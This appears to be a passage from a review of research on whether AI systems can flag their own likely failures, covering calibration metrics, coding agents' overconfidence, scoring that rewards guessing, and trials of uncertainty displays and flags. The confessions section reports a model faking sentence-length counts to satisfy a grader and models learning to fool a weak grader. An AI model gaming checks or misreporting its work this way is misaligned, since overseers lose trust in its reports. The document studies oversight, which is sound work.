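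Users could keep their own records, but only 20% of the developers in a survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

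## Tests of whether AI systems can recognise their own likely failures

Few users log or audit what their agents do, so it would help if agents marked the doubtful parts of their own work. To do this, an agent needs some signal of where it is likely to fail. Stated confidence is the easiest signal to test, because researchers can ask a model how sure it is and compare its answer with the outcome.

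### Measuring calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar stated confidence. They then compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*s*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here group *i* contains *n*ᵢ of the *N* answers, with success rate *s*ᵢ and average confidence *c*ᵢ. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

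The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of successes above a confidence threshold against the share of failures above it, as the threshold moves. The area equals the share of success–failure pairs that the confidence scores rank correctly, as in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (*W* + ½*T*) / (*S* × *F*)

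With *S* successes and *F* failures, there are *S* × *F* pairs. *W* is the number of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, and *T* is the number of ties. Perfect ranking gives a score of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose three models each attempt ten tasks, succeed on seven and fail on three:

| Model | Confidence on the 7 successes | Confidence on the 3 failures | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
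| A | 70% on all | 70% on all | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on four, 60% on three | 80% on one, 60% on two | 0 | 0.62 |
| C | 95% on all | 90% on all | 0.305 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an overseer choose which tasks to recheck. An overseer with time to recheck three tasks can only pick at random, and will find 0.9 failures on average. With model B, the overseer can pick three of the five tasks on which the model is less confident, and will find 1.2 failures on average. With model C, the overseer finds all three failures, even though model C has by far the worst calibration.

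Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Anyone who has seen model C's record can learn to read 95% as success and 90% as failure, but relabelling can't separate model A's successes from its failures because its scores are all identical.

### Coding agents that predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models, all since superseded, attempt 100 programming tasks. On average, a task required changes to 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it.

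The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after it finished. In one version of the final review, they told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
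| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after finishing | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Across all the methods, 62% of the success estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

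Seeing the finished work didn't help the agents tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it. One task involved a new dark-mode setting for a web browser. Before starting, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that it might not know the exact internal name the setting needed. After seeing a plausible-looking patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing coherent code draws attention away from what made the task hard, much as it does for human reviewers.

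All three models had a higher AUROC before starting than after finishing, but the differences could be due to chance. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. Claude's interval ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before starting and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. Most of the reported intervals include 0.5, so many of the models' estimates may have been no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

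The estimates usually fell as the work went on. Claude's average was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters. Average confidence fell almost equally on tasks that ended in success and tasks that ended in failure, so the drop would give an overseer little warning of failure. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. Gemini was the exception, as its estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second.

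This declining confidence made the agents look better calibrated. Three quarters of the way through, GPT's calibration error was 0.19, lower than at any other stage, even though its AUROC was only 0.53. When an agent fails most tasks, it can improve its calibration just by lowering its confidence on all of them.

When told to look for bugs, GPT lowered its estimates of success by about 11 points on successful work and 12 on failed work, so the instruction reduced its confidence but barely helped it tell the two apart. Kaddour and colleagues cut the calibration error of its ordinary estimates from 0.42 to 0.01 by applying a standard statistical correction. That correction can't improve how well the estimates rank successful work above failed work.

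When hunting for bugs, Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on failed work than on successful work. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a small fix that added a field to a list. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out and gave the fix 25%, and it did fail. But the improvement in telling failed work from successful work wasn't statistically significant, and bug-hunting more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

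Some of the apparent overconfidence could come from benchmark tests that reject valid fixes, but they would have to reject a great many to explain gaps of 34 to 55 percentage points. It is less clear how newer models would do. Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests included models released later, found better calibration but no consistent improvement in discrimination.

### Why training can reward guessing

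Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit.

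Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10 right. The second model looks more capable because it scores 70 rather than 60, although it also gave 30 wrong answers. A developer who selects by score will choose the model that hides its failure boundary.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so human ratings can also discourage models from expressing uncertainty.

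Language models also start guessing earlier in training, when they first learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Roughly, a calibrated model's error rate on these facts is at least the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to invent an answer at least 20% of the time.

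Before reinforcement learning, a model's confidence is often a good guide to whether its answer is correct, but later training can make it less reliable. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

When asked in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Repeating the question showed that its answers were unreliable, but a user who asked once would have seen a single date with no sign that it was wrong.

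### Scoring that makes honesty pay

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guessing model from the example above would then score 70 − 90 = −20, while the cautious model would still score 60.

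"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state a confidence threshold and penalise errors so that a model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. At a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0. This might suit medical advice better than trivia questions, and developers can choose the threshold to fit the work. The paper recommends adding the rule to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Its argument is about incentives, since a separate test for hallucination would do little if every other test still rewarded guessing.

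A second approach rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. Let *b* be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier penalty is (*b* − *y*)². If the true probability is *p*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *p*)*b*²

which is smallest when *b* equals *p*. On its own, this penalty has a loophole, since a model can avoid it completely by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for each right answer closes the loophole. A model that states its confidence honestly then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

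Kaddour and colleagues cite 2025 work by Damani and colleagues that builds a calibration reward into reinforcement learning. Such a reward also favours some discrimination. In the ten-task example, model B's average Brier penalty is 0.20 and model A's is 0.21. This difference is small, though, and no reward can make a model report a distinction it cannot detect.

### Training models to confess

A model may also recognise that it has taken a shortcut but not report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to expose such cases by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a "confession", after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

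A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward, and keep the proceeds of the crime.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and added "(12)" or "(18)" after them, apparently to satisfy a grader. It then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement. A user who trusted the printed counts would not have noticed the failure.

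Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

The researchers also used a weak grader. As training went on, the model got better at fooling it with its main answers, and the true quality of those answers fell. The model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader judged them. The researchers think an honest, supported account is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one.

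A critic in the forum discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* doubts that this will last. Checking a model's claim that "this is fine" can take as much work as checking the original answer, and a grader that can't do that work can't reward honesty over false reassurance. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and did the training on a small scale.

The pattern of misses matters more to an overseer looking for a failure boundary. Nearly all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. Confessions can therefore reveal shortcuts the model recognises, but they add little when it mistakenly judges that a broken program works. The coding agents' confident reviews of failed patches suggest such cases are common.

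### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. By the formula above, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The company, which compares AI models, also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

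The rate is the number of wrong answers a model gives per 100 questions it fails to answer correctly. The remaining questions get a partial answer or none.

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, but 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon in overall ability. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, had a rate of only 8%, so greater capability clearly doesn't guarantee a lower rate.

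The hallucination rate is a poor guide to how often a model's answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. But of its answers that were either right or wrong, about 87% were right. That record fits a model that answers when it is fairly sure and is sometimes mistaken, so "guessing" may be too harsh a word.

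Still, the rate matters to anyone who uses abstention as a cue. When Gemini 4 Argon lacked the relevant knowledge, it nearly always indicated this, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra more often gave an answer that looked like all its others.

Developers can quickly change how often a model guesses. Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its successor's rate was 38 points lower. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose slightly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The older figures come from an earlier version of the test and aren't strictly comparable with the newest ones, but that difference can't explain changes this large. Models can therefore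 guess less without becoming less accurate, though the results don't show how the developers achieved this.

The test measures recall of facts. A model that can detect when it can't recall a date may still fail to detect that its code is broken, and a coding agent can't simply decline every step where its confidence is low. Deployed agents sometimes stop to ask questions, but counting those questions doesn't measure whether they ask at the right moments.

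### Can a second model do the flagging?

If a model can't recognise its own errors, another model might. Agreement between the two is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed when asked before the coding work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right.

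Using a reviewer model from another company didn't reliably make reviews stricter. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, analyse the simplest version of the problem, in which two models each judge whether the same claims are true. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is

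false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The rate at which two models accept the same false claims is the overlap expected by chance plus a term that depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, and the weaker model exposes 90% of the better one's mistakes by disagreeing. If the correlation is 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' text answers, both accept 2.1%, and the weaker model exposes only 57%.

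The researchers tested 15 models with publicly available weights, from five model families. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading their judgements. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% by that method, and it rose slightly by another. The first term of the formula explains why. An overseer gains more from a checker that makes few errors than from one whose errors are merely different.

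Both of those methods use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a claim). After the researchers adjusted the methods to answer "true" equally often, false agreement was 13.3% for text answers and 9.1% for the first type of probe. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were no less correlated. When the researchers used probes instead of text answers, the second model exposed about 40% of the better model's mistakes.

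Still, the probes show that a model's activations can contain signs of error that its answer leaves out. Among claims that both models had accepted, a classifier trained on these activations distinguished false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both. On unfamiliar kinds of claim, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, about as good as Claude's estimates before it started coding. Training such a classifier also requires examples with known correct answers.

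Some shared errors are visible without an answer key. If a model agrees that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, one of those answers must be wrong. If two models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the shared error stays hidden. In an example the researchers give, two models share 10 errors in 100 such pairs of statements, and the contradictions reveal 6 of them. A model trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself, so this improvement removes the cue from the models that people would most want to use.

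On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false. These figures would be much lower in ordinary use, because half of the test claims were deliberately false. The models also had to judge the claims without reasoning first, and stronger models that can reason may do better.

### Do better models share more errors?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

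similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If two models with the same accuracy are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for whether two models choose the same wrong option and how much probability they give it.

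In one study, researchers sorted models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it.

When nine models marked other models' answers without an answer key, they also gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

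Faulty answer keys could account for part of the trend towards more correlated errors in more capable models, because they make all the best models appear to fail on the same questions. They can't fully explain shared errors, since Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 on simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes. But that result doesn't show that the correlation grows with capability. The models Goel and colleagues compared are also now old.

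Even if the correlation between two models' errors grows, a more accurate pair can let fewer errors through. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Each then catches 60% of the other's mistakes, and both accept the same false claim 8% of the time. If their successors each accept only 5% of false claims but the correlation doubles to 0.5, each catches just under half of the other's mistakes. Yet both successors accept only 2.6% of false claims, about a third as many as the first pair would for the same number of claims.

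### Checkers that reject good work

A second model can also fail by objecting too often. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models could always see the reviews that proved it. They also varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about the checks it had supposedly made.

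The checkers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the assistant had written, although the researchers had expected that a long account of the checks might make the checkers less careful. Longer accounts made some checkers more suspicious of correct work. The worst affected checker wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account of the checks and 96% when it saw the most detailed ones. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described helped considerably.

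The longer accounts barely affected the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so this weakness may fade as checkers improve. Detection was near-perfect, but it may be worse in real use, where a checker often has to find the evidence itself.

Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the worst affected checker flags all 10. With no account to read, it also flags about 52 of the 90 correct ones, so about one in six flagged recommendations is wrong. With the most detailed accounts, it flags 86 of the 90 correct ones, so about one in ten flagged recommendations is wrong, which is about the same rate a person would find by checking recommendations at random.

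## Trials of uncertainty displays, flags and other ways to show limits

A warning of likely failure helps only if it makes people more careful at the right times. One way to judge a design is to compare how often people accept a system's right outputs with how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose they accept 90% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. If a warning lowers these figures to 70% and 40%, people are more cautious but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If it lowers them to 88% and 30%, the gap grows to 58 points, and people's reliance matches correctness much more closely.

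### Displays of how sure a car is

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues used seven bars on the dashboard to continuously show drivers how confident a self-steering car was. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues recount in *Automation Transparency* that drivers who saw the bars spent longer on other tasks than drivers who didn't, but took back control faster. Heesen and Baumann (2013) reported in *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* that such information helped drivers understand the car better than conventional alarms did.

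Kunze and colleagues ran a simulator study with 34 people. During a 20-minute motorway drive, fog cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to as little as 90. One group saw a stylised heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened, while the other group had no display. Everyone also did a visual search task on a tablet. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car signalled the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would otherwise have hit a stopped vehicle.

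Drivers with the heartbeat trusted the car less in thick fog, did less of the search task and looked at the road more. Drivers without it trusted the car about equally in all conditions, even though they could see the fog and the researchers had told them that the car could fail. The heartbeat only tracked visibility, so it probably helped mainly by showing drivers that fog affected the car. Telling them this beforehand might have had some of the same effect.

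Drivers with the heartbeat also took over more safely. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They didn't react significantly faster, so they were probably safer because they already knew more about the traffic around them.

However, the heartbeat display took up drivers' attention. Shortly before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their time looking at it, and they reported more effort than the other group. They also solved fewer search problems even in clear weather, whereas Helldin's drivers had been able to do more besides driving. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who monitored such a display for a long time began to miss changes in it.

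The biggest gap in the evidence is that the car failed only when the display showed the most uncertainty, so we don't know what drivers would do if it failed at 50 beats per minute, just after the display had reassured them. Most trials are also short. Jansen, Colley and colleagues followed 50 people over three days, but the participants watched driving videos and rated their trust, safety and workload, so they never had to take over the driving.

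### Confidence in words and numbers

A language model can express doubt in the answer itself, and readers respond to the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Readers seem to respond less predictably to finer differences in meaning, since "I'm fairly sure it's" scored 68% and "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52%. That difference could be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase.

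Without wording that expresses uncertainty, people learn little from an answer about whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read explanations from three models, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Their estimates distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

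In a second experiment, the answers were worded to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match that confidence. Here, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

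This makes sense for people who don't know the subject. Suppose a model gives option A a 40% chance and the other three options 20% each. A is probably wrong, but it is still the best choice. When participants did overrule the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a similar result by Zhang and colleagues. Showing an AI's confidence led people to accept its high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI.

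An AI's expressions of doubt are more useful to people who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw an AI's answers, four of which were right. For some of these participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but...") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

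First-person hedges still lowered participants' agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised their accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar questions, and the AI was again right half the time. The displays showed the AI model's own uncertainty estimates as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, or highlights on doubtful words.

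| Study and display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim: no hedges at all | 88.5% | 67.0% | 22 |
| Kim: answers with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41 |
| Kim: other answers shown to the same group | 92.2% | 56.4% | 36 |
| Kim: answers with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31 |
| Kim: other answers shown to the same group | 94.8% | 67.2% | 28 |
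| Villavicencio: no display | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 |
| Villavicencio: one score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 |
| Villavicencio: scored reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 |
| Villavicencio: highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 |

Random hedges probably helped because they prompted people to check. In the group with first-person hedges, participants reported searching the internet themselves for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Checking can reveal whether an answer is right even if the hedge was placed at random. Kim and colleagues' breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, so the exact gaps should be read with some caution.

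The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, random hedges would help only if the AI was wrong more than about 26% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a random hedge would lower people's accuracy from about 90% to 87%, so hedges on a more accurate AI's answers would need to fall mainly on its errors.

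Checking also took time. In the group shown impersonal hedges, participants spent 2.2 minutes on questions with a hedge and 1.8 minutes on the others. People without AI spent 1.6 minutes per question and got 74% right, so participants did better without this particular AI. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, which a developer might find hard to accept.

Villavicencio and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy from any of their displays. The smaller gap with a single score could be due to chance, and no display significantly improved how closely people's agreement with the AI tracked whether it was right. Highlighting words made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The diagram of reasoning steps reduced the share of questions for which people clicked on a source to 32%, from 56% without a display. The researchers suggest that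 the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, people replaced outside evidence with the AI's estimate of its own reliability, which is often too high.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked claims in answers about scholarly papers to the supporting evidence. Participants reported less trust in the language model, but didn't rely on it significantly less. Several made few edits, which the researchers attribute partly to time pressure.

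Rechkemmer and Yin, as summarised by Poelitz and colleagues, found that the accuracy people had observed in an AI affected their acceptance of its output more than its stated confidence did. A very good record could therefore lead people to disregard a warning on the rare answer that needs one.

### Flags and false alarms

A flag turns a continuous measure of uncertainty into a yes-or-no warning. The designer picks a threshold, and the system flags every output whose uncertainty is above it. A lower threshold flags more errors but also more correct outputs.

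Poelitz and colleagues give realistic figures for a weak signal. They prompted three AI models to report their uncertainty about choosing a puzzle piece and considered flagging the more uncertain half of the models' choices. This would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong choices, but also flagged 41% to 48% of the right ones. The table compares a weak flag like this, which catches 60% of errors and flags 45% of correct outputs, with a hypothetical good flag that catches 90% of errors and flags 5% of correct outputs. Each row covers 1,000 outputs.

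| Flag | Error rate | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 60 of 100 | 405 of 900 | 87% |
| Weak | 1% | 6 of 10 | 446 of 990 | 99% |
| Good | 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 33% |
| Good | 1% | 9 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 85% |

When errors are rare, most flags are false even if the flag is good, but they can still save an overseer a lot of time. If checking an output takes two minutes, an overseer needs about two hours to check the 59 flagged outputs in the last row and find nine errors. Checking all 1,000 would take 33 hours and find only one more. However, an overseer who keeps finding that six out of seven flags are false may stop taking them seriously.

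A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose it catches 60% of errors and flags only 0.5% of correct outputs. At a 1% error rate, the overseer gets about 11 flags per 1,000 outputs, six of them correct. Going back to the looser threshold would catch three more errors but require about 48 more checks, or 16 per error. Those checks are worth doing if an undetected error could kill a patient, but not if it is a typing mistake.

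Poelitz and colleagues tested flags with 210 participants, using recordings of a game. In the game, a person who can see a target pattern describes a piece, and an AI picks one from a set of 24 that the person can't see. Participants took the person's place and decided whether to accept the AI's moves, 36% of which were right. One group saw flags that the researchers had placed on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Another saw flags based on the model's stated uncertainty.

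| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| Description, with flags on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
| Description, with flags from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 |

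Flags that marked only errors widened the gap from 22 to 37 points. Flags based on the model's uncertainty narrowed it to 10, so participants would have done better with the description alone. On these moves, the model's uncertainty predicted errors no better than chance. Random hedges had helped in Kim's study, but participants there could search the internet. In the puzzle study, the description was the only evidence about the chosen piece, and random flags seem to have distracted people from it.

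These flags also show how accurate the signal has to be. The perfectly placed ones were created for the experiment, since a system that knew exactly which moves were wrong wouldn't make them. The participants were judging recordings, so they couldn't ask the AI a question and see what happened.

### Does no flag mean no problem?

People may treat an unmarked output as safe. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights faulty arguments on web pages. It discusses this risk as the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some content make the rest seem more accurate than it is.

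An unflagged output deserves less trust when the flag is weak, but it looks the same to an overseer either way. If 10% of all outputs are wrong, the good flag in the example leaves 10 errors among 865 unflagged outputs, or 1.2%. The weak flag leaves 40 among 535, or 7.5%, which is not much better than the overall rate.

In Kim and colleagues' study, people who saw hedges on some answers did not accept more of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge. They accepted 56% of them when the hedges were in the first person and 67% when the hedges were impersonal, compared with 67% among people who saw no hedges. This is rough evidence that people didn't treat a missing hedge as a guarantee that the answer was right. The first-person hedges may even have made people warier of every answer.

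That is reassuring, but only for a short session in which half the answers carried a hedge. Even then, one participant reported that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". A flag that appears once a week and is usually right would give people much more reason to relax between flags.

### When the system hands the case back

In selective prediction, a system withholds a doubtful output instead of flagging it, and leaves the decision to a person. Gaube and colleagues treat this handover as the least demanding form of effective oversight, since the person doesn't have to catch the system's error. Designers often estimate the benefits of selective prediction by simulation, assuming that people will decide as they would have without any AI.

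In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. When the AI's prediction for one condition was wrong, some clinicians saw the prediction, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

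On these difficult decisions, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left significantly more conditions untreated than they had without AI. The effect was strongest among those who hadn't used AI at work before.

The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Everyone in that group had confirmed in advance that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so an explanation didn't prevent the problem. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients. Their system was also unrealistically good at choosing what to withhold, because it used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the withheld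 predictions were correct.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people classified images more accurately when they knew that a model had deferred to them. They were right 61.9% of the time when told only this, and 58.4% when told nothing about the model. The researchers think that people took the deferral as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder. People who were also shown the model's prediction were less accurate than those told only about the deferral.

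In the image study, the model withheld its whole judgement. In the hospital study, it withheld one judgement while showing others about the same patient, which may make the missing one easier to misread. Designers who want to use selective prediction should therefore test what kinds of mistakes people make when the model withholds a judgement, as well as how many.

### Limits described in advance

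A developer can also describe a system's limits before anyone uses it. The simplest and most common version is a general warning that AI can make mistakes. This takes almost no effort to add, but it applies equally to every output, so it can help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones only by prompting them to check.

Trials of general warnings are mostly discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that was too eager to agree with them. A permanent banner identifying it as an AI did not detectably change their opinion of it. Banners describing its eagerness to agree lowered people's opinion of its objectivity and quality, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

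*The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that people who saw a disclaimer at the top of AI-written information rated the disclaimer's influence no higher than people who saw no disclaimer did (3.11 against 3.12). Some took disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said a disclaimer had increased their confidence. More specific messages may do better. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested risk messages about using language models for health information, but it measured how sure people felt about when to rely on the models, not whether they relied on them at the right times.

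Manufacturers can instead state the conditions in which a system works, such as motorways in clear weather, or train people on examples of failure. Overseers can apply this information to a particular case if they remember it at the right moment. In the Volvo test-track experiment, drivers trained on the car's limits hit the obstacle almost as often as those given only clear instructions, though the groups' drives also differed in other ways.

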